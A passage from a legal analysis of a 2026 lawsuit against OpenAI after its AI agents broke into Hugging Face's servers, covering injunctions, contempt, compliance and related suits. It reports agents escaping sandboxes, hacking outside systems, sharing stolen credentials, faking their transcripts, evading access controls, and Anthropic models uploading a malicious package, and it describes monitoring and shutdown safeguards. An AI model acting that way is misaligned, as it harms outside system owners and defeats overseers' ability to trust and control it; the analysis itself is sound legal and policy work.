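The comparison of harms is closer. Without an injunction, LASST risks only more lost staff time. It would want the judge to count harm to the public too, because another attack could expose private data or disrupt a service that many people use. Money might not repair that damage, which is the usual reason for acting before trial. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint goes further, quoting Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A judge deciding whether the case against OpenAI can wait a year or two for trial would want evidence about OpenAI's current tests rather than another company's warning about the worst case.

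Under *IT Corp.*, if a government body shows that it will probably win under a law that expressly provides for injunctions, the judge also presumes that the public's harm outweighs the defendant's. The California Attorney General could rely on this presumption in his own suit, but LASST can't, so it would have to prove with evidence that the balance of harm favors an injunction.

OpenAI would have trouble showing that the access ban hurts it, since it has no legitimate interest in knowingly breaking into other people's computers. It could argue that uncertainty about the ban would make it delay useful security tests. That argument is plausible for the ban on unfair practices, which might cover the tests themselves, but less so for the access ban. OpenAI could also ask why LASST needs emergency protection when it waited more than two months to sue and, as far as press reports show, didn't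 then ask for a preliminary injunction.

California law requires a private plaintiff that wins a preliminary injunction to provide a financial guarantee, in case the court later decides it shouldn't have issued the order. If OpenAI persuaded the judge that the order could delay a major model, the guarantee might be more than a small nonprofit could afford. The guarantee should be low if the order bans only knowing hacking.

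Because LASST is asking for a prohibition, the access ban would probably stay in force if OpenAI appealed. In California, an appeal normally suspends an injunction that orders a defendant to do something new, such as building safeguards, but not one that only forbids conduct.

On the present evidence, a judge would more likely refuse a preliminary injunction than grant one. A new attack, or internal records showing that someone at OpenAI knew about the earlier one, could quickly change that.

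### An order to obey the law

OpenAI already has to obey CDAFA, so it can object that LASST's order would add nothing except the threat of contempt. Courts dislike injunctions that just tell a defendant to follow the law. In *NLRB v. Express Publishing* (1941), a newspaper publisher had illegally refused to bargain with a union, and the federal labor board ordered it not to violate its employees' rights in any manner. The US Supreme Court narrowed the order because one violation of a statute doesn't justify a general order to obey all of it. Otherwise the publisher could have faced contempt over a dispute unrelated to the original one.

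The access ban is much narrower than the labor board's order because it forbids only the conduct LASST complains of, not CDAFA's other offenses. Section 17202 would also have little purpose if a judge couldn't issue an injunction whose terms match a criminal law. And the injunction would add the threat of contempt, which matters here because prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and Hugging Face hasn't sued it.

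LASST asks the court to ban all "unlawful or unfair business practices." That ban would cover conduct that has nothing to do with hacking, which is the same fault the court corrected in *Express Publishing*. A judge would almost certainly strike the ban or limit it to the testing and use of AI agents.

### Vagueness

Because a defendant can go to jail for contempt, an injunction has to make reasonably clear what it forbids. The leading California case is *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997). San Jose had obtained an injunction against members of a street gang who had taken over a neighborhood. The California Supreme Court reviewed two of its terms and upheld both. One banned the members from appearing in public there with any other known gang member. The other forbade them to confront, annoy or harass residents. The court reasoned that words like "annoy" may be vague alone but were clear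 enough in an order that had a specific purpose and covered four blocks.

Another problem with the ban on being seen with gang members was that a defendant might not know that the person next to him belonged to the gang. The court answered that the city would have to prove he knew. LASST has written the same protection into its access ban with the word "knowingly", which makes the ban harder to enforce but easier to defend against a charge of vagueness.

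"Without authorization" is less clear. It plainly covers stolen passwords and break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. But the nonprofits in the Irreplaceable Education Fund case also describe an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data, and people could reasonably disagree whether that is unauthorized access or just a failure to pay. Judges and lawyers have argued about the phrase for decades without finding it too vague to use in criminal laws. For more certainty, the judge could define unauthorized access in the order as getting past a login or another technical barrier without the owner's permission.

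Nothing similar would fix the word "unfair". California's courts don't agree on what it means in the UCL, so OpenAI's engineers could hardly work it out before each test. LASST's fallback covers only knowing practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which narrows the subject but doesn't solve this problem. A judge who thought OpenAI's tests were unfair would need to identify and forbid the unfair part, such as running agents without safeguards in an environment with a route to the internet.

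### Whether judges should stay out of it

That kind of order would also invite the objection that judges shouldn't design AI tests. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a health insurer paid a doctors' group a fixed amount per patient, and the group was supposed to pay the hospital from that money. The group went bankrupt and left the hospital unpaid. The hospital's owner sued the insurer under the UCL for shifting its financial risk to a group that couldn't bear it. An appeals court declined to decide the claim because it would have had to work out how the health insurance business should distribute risk, which it considered a job for lawmakers and regulators.

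OpenAI could say the same about AI testing. Deciding how much isolation is enough, or when researchers can switch off safeguards, takes technical knowledge that judges don't have, and a mistake could make the tests less useful. The legislature has also begun to regulate advanced AI through SB 53, and it might prefer to set such rules itself.

Later courts haven't treated *Desert Healthcare* as a reason to reject every case about a difficult industry. One appeals court followed it in 2007 and refused to enforce nursing-home staffing rules, but another let a similar staffing suit go ahead in 2012. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), parents challenged a health plan's refusal to cover certain treatments for autism. The appeals court allowed the case to proceed because the judge would only have to interpret a contract and a statute, not make health policy.

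The access ban doesn't cross that line. The legislature has already decided that people may not knowingly enter computers without permission, and judges regularly decide whether someone has done so. The judge wouldn't need to know how to build a secure test environment. The unfairness claim is closer to *Desert Healthcare*, because the judge would have to weigh the value of a realistic hacking test against the danger to outsiders. LASST could reduce the difficulty by arguing only that OpenAI should have isolated the test better. Courts answer roughly that kind of question, with the help of expert witnesses, in negligence cases about factories and hospitals.

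A judge uneasy about any of this might prefer to leave the matter to the Attorney General, who doesn't need standing under section 17204 and is asking the same court for a broader order against the same defendants. The UCL doesn't require private plaintiffs to defer to the state. But if California won first, LASST would have to explain what its own injunction would still prevent.

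## What the order would require of agent testing and deployment

Under the access ban, OpenAI could no longer let an agent enter or stay in someone else's computer once its staff knew that the owner hadn't agreed. The ban is the part of LASST's request that a judge is most likely to grant, and it would change OpenAI's daily work less than one might expect.

### What the words require

The ban would forbid OpenAI from sending an agent into a computer that the company knows it has no permission to enter. It would also require staff who find an agent already inside such a computer to stop it, because anyone who knowingly lets the access continue is causing it from then on. LASST's wording sets no deadline for stopping the agent. Since contempt requires wilful disobedience, a judge would probably allow staff enough time to check that an alert was genuine, but would probably be much less lenient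 if they confirmed a break-in and then let the run finish.

Switching off an agent may not be enough to comply with the order, because a program the agent started on an outside server can keep running. In July, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They also shared credentials, so stopping one agent didn't keep the others out. OpenAI would risk breaching the order if it knew about a leftover program or a shared password and did nothing. The ban doesn't mention notifying victims, but OpenAI couldn't log in to clean up without the server owner's permission, so in practice it would often have to contact them to end the access.

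Beyond these duties, the ban requires no particular safeguard, not even written permission or records. OpenAI could run an agent on a computer with an open internet connection and still comply, as long as the agent kept to its task.

### What a careful company would add

Isolation is the most obvious precaution, because an agent that can't reach outside computers can't break into them. OpenAI's test environment had one deliberate opening in July, a server that agents fetched software from. A developer can avoid needing such an opening by copying the necessary software into the environment before the test and then cutting the connection.

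It also has to check that the internet connection is cut. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

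Anthropic put only part of the blame on the setup. It also judged the behavior misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Telling a model that every target is fake makes a configuration mistake more dangerous because the model has less reason to be careful. A simple precaution is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

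If LASST's order had applied to Anthropic, these incidents probably wouldn't have breached it, because the staff believed that the targets were simulated. Even a judge willing to attribute a model's knowledge to its developer would find a breach harder to establish than in OpenAI's case, because Anthropic's models had been told that the attacks were allowed, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote that theirs were out of scope.

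When a test involves a real company's computers, OpenAI should get permission in writing. A phone call would satisfy the order, but a document can list the computers, the dates and the permitted methods. Staff can then check an agent's actions against it, and OpenAI has evidence if the owner later denies having agreed.

Monitoring is less straightforward because the ban depends on knowledge, but OpenAI would still be unwise to watch its agents less. Cutting back on monitoring after losing a case about an undetected attack would look like a deliberate attempt to avoid finding out. It would give LASST evidence of willful blindness, of which it now has little. An unnoticed break-in would also do more damage, for which the victim could sue.

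Good records would help a judge decide what staff knew and when. A developer would want to log when each alert arrived, who read it and what they did next. It shouldn't rely on agents' transcripts as proof of what the agents did, because OpenAI's agents sometimes faked theirs in July. Logs from the network and the underlying computers are better evidence, provided agents can't edit those too. Such records could help LASST prove a violation, but they could also protect a company whose staff honestly believed they had fixed a problem.

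### Agents leave a closed test and nobody notices

On the usual reading of "knowingly", OpenAI would not breach the order if its agents escaped from a sealed test, broke into another company's computers and left before anyone at OpenAI found out. This would be true even if OpenAI's staff had been careless.

In its August decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it was (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). That helps LASST show that OpenAI was responsible for the access, because somebody must be using the tool and no customer was involved. But it also makes it harder for LASST to argue that the agents knew what they were doing, because a tool doesn't know anything in the legal sense.

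What the order would require changes once somebody notices what an agent is doing, and an incident on September 20, 2026 shows how much that timing could matter. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives OpenAI's timeline. An agent working on a training task that involved searching found a gap in the environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

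Sending questions to a chatbot that is open to the public probably isn't unauthorized access, so this incident wouldn't have breached the order. But if the agent had been inside a private database, the delay would have been a serious problem. OpenAI could defend the first 15 minutes easily, and perhaps the next half hour, while a reviewer worked out what was happening, but it would have much more trouble explaining the remaining two hours.

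The delay also seems out of line with OpenAI's own policy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, said that a likely breach of a critical security boundary would set off a highest-priority alert. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI may have given the September alert a lower priority. Or the kill switch may have failed, as the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) suggests. A failed switch could be a defense to contempt, because a court can't punish a company for disobeying an order it was unable to obey, but the defense would be weaker the second time.

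### Staff learn of outside access and restart the test

Restarting a test in which agents broke into another company is the case most likely to breach the order, but whether it does depends on what staff did before restarting. If they knew that the agents had used a particular hole and restarted the same test without closing it, they would be practically certain of another break-in, and a judge could reasonably find that they knowingly caused the access. The breach would be even clearer if the agents were still inside the other company's computers when the test resumed.

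If staff fixed the hole and had good reason to think the fix would work, a second break-in probably wouldn't violate the order. OpenAI would say this describes its restart on July 7, when, as far as the public record shows, its responders didn't know that agents had broken into anyone else's computers.

The uncertain cases lie between these two. Staff might fix the flaw they know about without asking whether the agents had found others. Or they might leave old messages and stolen passwords where new agents can read them, giving agents in the restarted test a way in. A judge would want to know what evidence staff had that the agents could no longer get out, and whether anyone had tested the repair. In July, staff could plausibly have answered that they had blocked the flaw, but that answer would be less convincing after agents got past the rebuilt server within hours.

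OpenAI was more cautious in September than in July, when it resumed testing two days after discovering that agents controlled its server. This time, according to 日本時事新聞, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers. The access ban wouldn't have required this 11-day pause. But if agents had escaped again on October 2, the pause and the added blocks would have been strong evidence that OpenAI didn't expect another escape.

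### A customer's agent gets past a site's login

When a customer is using the agent, it becomes less clear who is accessing the website. It also matters whose password the agent uses.

If a customer tells an agent to log in with a stolen password, the access is plainly unauthorized. OpenAI normally wouldn't know, because it can't check who owns every password its customers type. It would find out if the victim complained and identified the account, or if its own monitoring caught the customer. From then on, OpenAI would have to stop the agent to be safe.

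The harder case is a customer who uses their own password on a site that bans AI agents. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was about this, because an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop for users. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the user is the one accessing the site, which would help OpenAI if its agent also worked through the customer's own browser.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a court might reach a different result for an agent that contacts a site's servers directly. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid such direct connections.

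That may be sensible legal advice, but where the software runs is a strange basis for deciding who is responsible, since the customer gives the same instruction and the website receives much the same visit either way. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that the decision encourages courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users. He says the provider becomes legally responsible at an "undefined and currently invisible line".

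The San Francisco judge in LASST's case wouldn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, because federal courts don't have final authority over California law. LASST's wording also expressly mentions AI agents, while the statute doesn't. The Ninth Circuit's reading would still carry weight, particularly since the judge could hold OpenAI in contempt based on a meaning that wasn't clear in advance.

If a website's owner sent OpenAI a cease-and-desist letter, OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that the owner objected. It could still argue that the customer's permission was enough or that the customer was the one accessing the site. Amazon sent Perplexity such a letter, after telling it before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the store.

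A cautious developer would let websites recognize its agents and would respect a site's decision to block them. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short label called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognize its assistant. The order wouldn't require OpenAI to use an identifying label, but an agent that disguises itself to get past a block would give LASST a much stronger case.

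### An agent tests a company that has agreed to it

An agent that attacks a company's computers with the owner's permission wouldn't breach the order, even if it stole passwords and took control of every server, because the company may have asked for that. The order therefore shouldn't stop OpenAI from helping companies find their own security weaknesses. 日本時事新聞 describes an OpenAI program called Daybreak, which gives stronger hacking capabilities to defenders OpenAI has vetted. A user who lied about having permission would be breaking the law, but OpenAI wouldn't be breaching the order unless it knew about the lie.

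Getting permission for a test is difficult because companies rarely own everything they use. The application that agents broke into on July 9 belonged to a customer of Modal Labs and ran on Modal's computers. That customer could have agreed to a test of its application, but not to an attack on Modal's platform. If an agent with permission to test the application then broke into the platform, its access would be unauthorized from that point. As with an agent that had escaped from a closed test, OpenAI wouldn't be in breach while nobody knew about the access, but it would have to stop the agent once somebody did.

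### OpenAI's safeguards since July

OpenAI has already gone well beyond what the access ban would require. Immediately after the hack, it paused any run in its research clusters that used advanced models and could execute code or use tools with internet access. By August 18, it had also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI said then that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

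OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had focused on models that staff were using and on the most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run with tools. The new system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it was checking. That is a large amount, and the order wouldn't require OpenAI to keep devoting it to monitoring.

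In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let its most advanced models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the full approach. For models still in research, the company relies mainly on containment, using restricted sandboxes, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computers, and a barrier between the whole cluster and the internet. OpenAI also has groups of its strongest models continually try to break out, which is a more demanding test than the rebuilt server seems to have had in July.

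OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. 日本時事新聞 reports that it works at the infrastructure level, so it doesn't rely on each researcher to write a stop function into a program. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. In a contempt case, this system would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that it couldn't shut its agents down. But the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to give the order. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started looking at the problem, and Control Room won't prevent a similar delay if staff hesitate to use it. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by making the shutdown automatic when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

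Safety cases are the least finished part of the testing and deployment process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, describes them as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before release. If LASST won its order, a safety case could become important evidence. It would support OpenAI's claim that it didn't expect a break-in if it explained why agents couldn't get out, but it would help LASST if it listed an open route to the internet and OpenAI went ahead anyway.

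These protections are strongest in research and change once employees start using a model for their work. The model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal Slack messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on the model's own behavior, automatic classifiers and monitoring. Before allowing this kind of use, it tests models for tendencies such as getting around security restrictions. By default, an automatic reviewer must check risky actions when employees use OpenAI's coding agent.

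The access ban would apply equally to these agents. If an employee's agent broke into a supplier's computer, it would raise the same question about knowledge, and OpenAI would have no customer to blame. Over time, OpenAI may have more trouble complying with the order where its agents are supposed to be online than in the closed test environment, which gets most of the attention because of what happened in July.

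### Contempt and civil penalties

If OpenAI broke the order, LASST could ask the same court to hold the company, but not its AI agents, in contempt. LASST would have to prove wilful disobedience beyond a reasonable doubt, because California treats punishment for contempt much like a criminal penalty. That standard is higher than the one LASST faces at trial, so evidence that wins the injunction might not be enough to enforce it.

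Section 17207 of the Business and Professions Code sets a separate penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of a UCL injunction. If the conduct continues, each day counts as another violation. Only public lawyers, chiefly the Attorney General, district attorneys and city attorneys, can sue for the penalty, and the money goes to the government. LASST could report a violation to them but couldn't collect the penalty.

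Neither statute specifies how to count violations by a group of AI agents. As an illustration, suppose the order had been in force in July and a court had found an intentional violation. The maximum civil penalty would be $6,000 if the attack counted as one violation, or $4.2 million if each of the roughly 700 agents counted separately. Counting every agent once for each of the three days from July 11 to 13 would triple that to $12.6 million, though many of them stopped early on July 12. Contempt fines are capped at $1,000 per act, so the maximum for 700 acts would be $700,000.

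A court would probably not count violations by the number of agents. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), California sought penalties from a company it accused of misleading people into buying encyclopedias. The state's Supreme Court counted the customers deceived rather than the false statements made to each one. That case involved a different penalty provision, but the same approach here would mean counting the companies or users whose computers or data the agents reached. This approach also makes more sense because the number of agents depends on how a developer divides up the work, and one agent working for a week could do more damage than 700 that each try a single password.

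Even $12.6 million isn't much for a company that spends as heavily as OpenAI. Under Section 17207, judges must consider a defendant's wealth, but they can't raise the penalty above the maximum. A change to the order would probably worry OpenAI more. After a violation, LASST could ask the judge to add the specific requirements it left out in September, such as offline testing or an outside monitor. OpenAI would then have trouble arguing that it could be trusted to choose its own safeguards.

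LASST would first have to find out about the violation. Its requested order doesn't require OpenAI to report break-ins, and in July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's policy is now to investigate safeguard failures whether or not they cause harm, and to disclose them when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and if people disagree, an internal safety group decides. Under this policy, OpenAI has already disclosed at least one relevant incident, in which a model in training got around the access controls on a government statistics site and took data. But OpenAI can change the policy, so LASST might do better to ask the judge for a reporting requirement.

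### Two earlier orders against AI companies

Two injunctions that courts had already issued in 2026 show what a more specific order can look like. One was against OpenAI, in the court where LASST later sued. A woman using the name Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her, and her claims included one under the UCL. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the man had been charged with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and was about to be released.

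The *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), dated April 10, requested a hearing on April 13. It asked the court to stop OpenAI from giving the man access to his account or any other OpenAI product, and to make the company ensure that he hadn't opened new accounts. That month, the court ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked.

In Doe's case, OpenAI knows which account the order covers and can block it, and anyone with access to the company's records can check whether it has. That leaves little room to argue about what OpenAI knew. The access ban LASST seeks covers every computer in the world and every agent OpenAI builds, so OpenAI could do its best to comply and still not know whether it had succeeded. Doe's request about new accounts comes closer to that problem, since a person can sign up under another name. Her lawsuit also asks for much broader changes, including an end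 to therapy through ChatGPT, which would be far harder to enforce than a block on one man.

In the other order, issued on March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access the protected parts of Amazon's site. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, Perplexity also couldn't use, create or take over Amazon accounts for that purpose. It had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way and later certify that it had complied.

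LASST could learn from those terms. Its access ban wouldn't require OpenAI to delete data that agents had taken, or require anyone at the company to confirm in writing that OpenAI was complying. Someone would have to investigate before signing such a certificate, which would make it harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance of a break-in, though it wouldn't prevent one.

Perplexity never had to obey the order. Judge Chesney delayed it for a week so that the company could appeal, and on March 16, a day before it was due to take effect, the Ninth Circuit suspended it, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). On August 4, the appeals court lifted it. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. The injunction remains lifted while the case continues in the trial court.

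The appeals judges also thought the order would harm the public. Judge Milan Smith wrote that it "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". OpenAI could quote that if LASST tried to restrict agents that customers use for shopping or office work. The quotation would help much less in defending a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which no customer had asked for. The court described computer hacking as the conduct the federal law was meant to prevent.

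In September, Amazon amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August decision relied on the finding that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. If Amazon can disprove that finding, Perplexity could lose its main defense, and OpenAI would have less reason to assume that its customers are the ones accessing the websites its agents visit.

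## The case since filing, October to December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, no news outlet had reported a case number, an assigned judge, a formal response from OpenAI, a hearing or a ruling in LASST's case. Some developments may have gone unreported, because journalists often ignore routine filings, which would appear only in the court's register. But the case is recent enough that OpenAI might not have had to file anything yet.

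### Deadlines for serving and answering the complaint

LASST had 60 days to serve (formally deliver) the complaint to both OpenAI organizations and file proof of service. Because the 60th day, November 28, was a Saturday, the deadline moved to Monday, November 30.

OpenAI has 30 days from service to respond. Before filing a demurrer, it must discuss its objections with LASST, and it can take another 30 days if the two sides can't talk in time. If LASST served the complaint the day after filing it, OpenAI's response was due on October 30, or November 30 with the extension. If LASST waited until the deadline for service, OpenAI has until December 30, or late January 2027 with the extension. The two sides can also agree on 15 more days without asking the judge.

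The court must hold a first planning conference within 180 days of the filing, by late March 2027. LASST can file a motion for a preliminary injunction at any time, even before the conference, normally with at least 16 court days' notice. Nobody has reported such a motion.

Two later lawsuits may affect which judge hears the case. In November, California's attorney general and the four nonprofits in the Irreplaceable Education Fund case sued the same two OpenAI organizations in the same court, partly over the same hack. Lawyers in California have to tell the court about related cases, and the court can then assign them all to one judge. This would reduce the risk of contradictory orders, but it might disadvantage LASST, because the judge could reasonably start with the state's case, in which the attorney general doesn't have to prove an injury.

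### What OpenAI can file

A demurrer is probably OpenAI's best first response because it lets the company challenge LASST's standing before handing over much evidence. It is less useful for disputing what OpenAI's staff knew, since the judge must assume the facts LASST alleges are true.

Whether an AI agent's knowledge can count as its developer's is mostly a question of law, so a judge could answer it at this stage. But a demurrer has to defeat a whole claim, and LASST also alleges willful blindness by employees and unfair conduct. A judge who thought either theory might work could let the claim proceed without addressing what software can know.

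If OpenAI won on a demurrer, the judge would probably let LASST amend its complaint. If it acts early enough, LASST can also amend the complaint once without permission, for instance to describe its diverted hours in more detail. To add a hack that happened after September 29, it would normally need the judge's permission to file a supplemental complaint.

OpenAI could also file an ordinary motion to strike, which removes part of a complaint and leaves the rest. The obvious target is LASST's request to ban all "unlawful or unfair business practices". A judge might find this request too broad, or might leave the wording of any injunction until after the trial.

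A special motion to strike, usually called an anti-SLAPP motion, is much more powerful. California created it so people could quickly end lawsuits meant to punish them for speaking out. The defendant has 60 days from service to file one, and filing normally halts the exchange of evidence. If the motion fails, the defendant can usually appeal immediately, and the case stops during the appeal.

OpenAI would have to show that LASST's claims arise from protected speech or petitioning, and hacking a company's servers is neither. The closest thing to either in the complaint is the public letter on cyber defense, which LASST cites as evidence that OpenAI acts unfairly. But LASST is suing over the hack and the testing practices, and the California Supreme Court held in *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017) that the speech must itself be the wrong the plaintiff is suing over, not merely evidence of it.

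The anti-SLAPP law also exempts some suits brought only in the public interest. LASST seeks no money for itself, so it has a good chance of qualifying, though it would have to show that a private suit was necessary. OpenAI could argue that the attorney general's suit makes this one unnecessary. If the exemption applied, OpenAI would also lose the right to an immediate appeal.

If none of these motions ends the case, OpenAI has to file an answer, in which it admits or denies the allegations and lists its defenses. LASST can demand documents ten days after service, without waiting for the answer, and a demurrer doesn't automatically stop these demands. OpenAI would probably object that its security records are too sensitive to share, and the judge could order LASST to keep them confidential.

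Those demands probably matter most to LASST at this stage, because the public record doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. LASST has no general right to see what the commission receives, but it can ask OpenAI for the same documents.

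OpenAI could next try to end the case without a trial by moving for summary judgment. Because of the notice periods, a judge normally couldn't hear the motion until nearly five months after OpenAI first appeared in the case.

### Why the case will probably stay in state court

OpenAI would like the case to be in federal court, where the rules on standing are strict, but it has little chance of moving it there. A defendant can move a case from state to federal court (removal) only if the plaintiff could have filed it there. This usually requires a claim under federal law, or a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states.

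Press accounts of LASST's complaint describe only California claims. LASST is based outside California, so OpenAI might try to remove the case to federal court on the ground that the parties are from different states. Federal law doesn't allow this when a defendant is sued in its home state, because this kind of removal exists to protect outsiders from local bias. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), both OpenAI organizations that LASST is suing are Delaware corporations with their principal place of business in San Francisco, which makes California one of their home states.

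The rule has a possible loophole because it applies to defendants that the plaintiff has "served". Some companies have avoided the rule by removing a case to federal court before the plaintiff could serve them. Federal judges disagree about whether this works, and nobody has reported OpenAI trying it. OpenAI can't use the loophole once LASST has served either organization.

Removing the case to federal court might not help OpenAI. If a federal court finds that the plaintiff in a removed case lacks standing under federal law, it must send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it. To stay in federal court, OpenAI would have to argue that LASST has standing, the opposite of what it would want to argue in the state court in San Francisco.

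OpenAI has already tried to remove a case to federal court in Florida, where it isn't a home-state defendant. Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint. In July, the state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). The dispute took up much of the summer, and by mid-September a federal judge had sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

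### A judge will decide the facts

UCL cases don't have juries. In *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020), district attorneys sued a company over how it sold a mortgage payment program. The company demanded a jury because they sought civil penalties as well as an injunction. The California Supreme Court refused, reasoning that the UCL's broad standards call for weighing that judges traditionally do. LASST wants only an injunction, so OpenAI would have an even weaker argument for a jury.

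One judge would therefore decide what OpenAI's staff knew, whether its testing was unfair and what an injunction should forbid. Without a jury, LASST couldn't rely on jurors' general alarm about AI. That probably weakens its case on what the staff knew, where its evidence is thin. But a judge can be more flexible than a jury about the result. If LASST proved only that OpenAI isolated its tests badly, the judge could issue an order about isolation.

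After a trial, either side can also ask the judge to explain the decision in writing, which would reveal much more than a jury's verdict. If the outcome depended on whether a company knows what its AI agents know, other judges could read the reasoning but wouldn't have to follow it.

### Florida's request to halt development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an order before LASST did. He sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, mostly over the way they marketed ChatGPT. On September 28 he filed a motion for a temporary injunction in the circuit court in Highlands County. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists the main terms. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from:

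- developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent
- misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is

The motion also covers ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and the way it prolongs conversations to keep people engaged. Only the term on unauthorized computer access has much to do with what happened at Hugging Face.

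To support it, Uthmeier cites that hack, the RubyGems attack, the access to Australia's Medicare portal and attempted hacks of US government websites. He also cites the Axios report about tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

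Uthmeier's most unusual argument is that OpenAI already agrees with him. Its leaders have publicly called for slower development and government rules, so, in his words, they have asked the government to "tie them to the mast". He invited Altman to join the request. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That reply is fair, because a company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still oppose an order that stops only its own work.

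Florida also has a procedural problem, because a temporary injunction should relate to the claims in the complaint. Florida's complaint predates the Hugging Face hack and asks the court to stop OpenAI's deceptive practices "in the State of Florida". *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists what the state wanted in June, including items on children's data, safety claims, negligence and public nuisance, but no halt to development.

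Unless Florida has since amended its complaint, OpenAI can object that the state is asking for more while the case is pending than it could win in a final judgment. OpenAI could also object that a county court in Florida shouldn't control research in California. The terms about minors and marketing are much closer to the original lawsuit, so a judge could grant some of those and refuse the rest.

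Reuters reported in mid-November that the motion was still pending, according to Bot Mutiny, and no outlet had reported a ruling by December 5. Reuters also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and wouldn't resume until more safeguards were in place. If "filing" means the September motion, the order of events is wrong, because the pause began on September 20, eight days before the motion, and Walker and Lotz were already describing it on the day Uthmeier filed. The pause also ended on October 1, weeks before the Reuters report. The spokesperson's statement therefore isn't good evidence that OpenAI stopped because of Florida, or that a court order is unnecessary now.

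Eight other states sued OpenAI on October 14, mostly over different harms, such as ChatGPT's effects on children and its part in suicides and violence. Iowa's suit is the closest to LASST's case because it adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### The November suit against five companies

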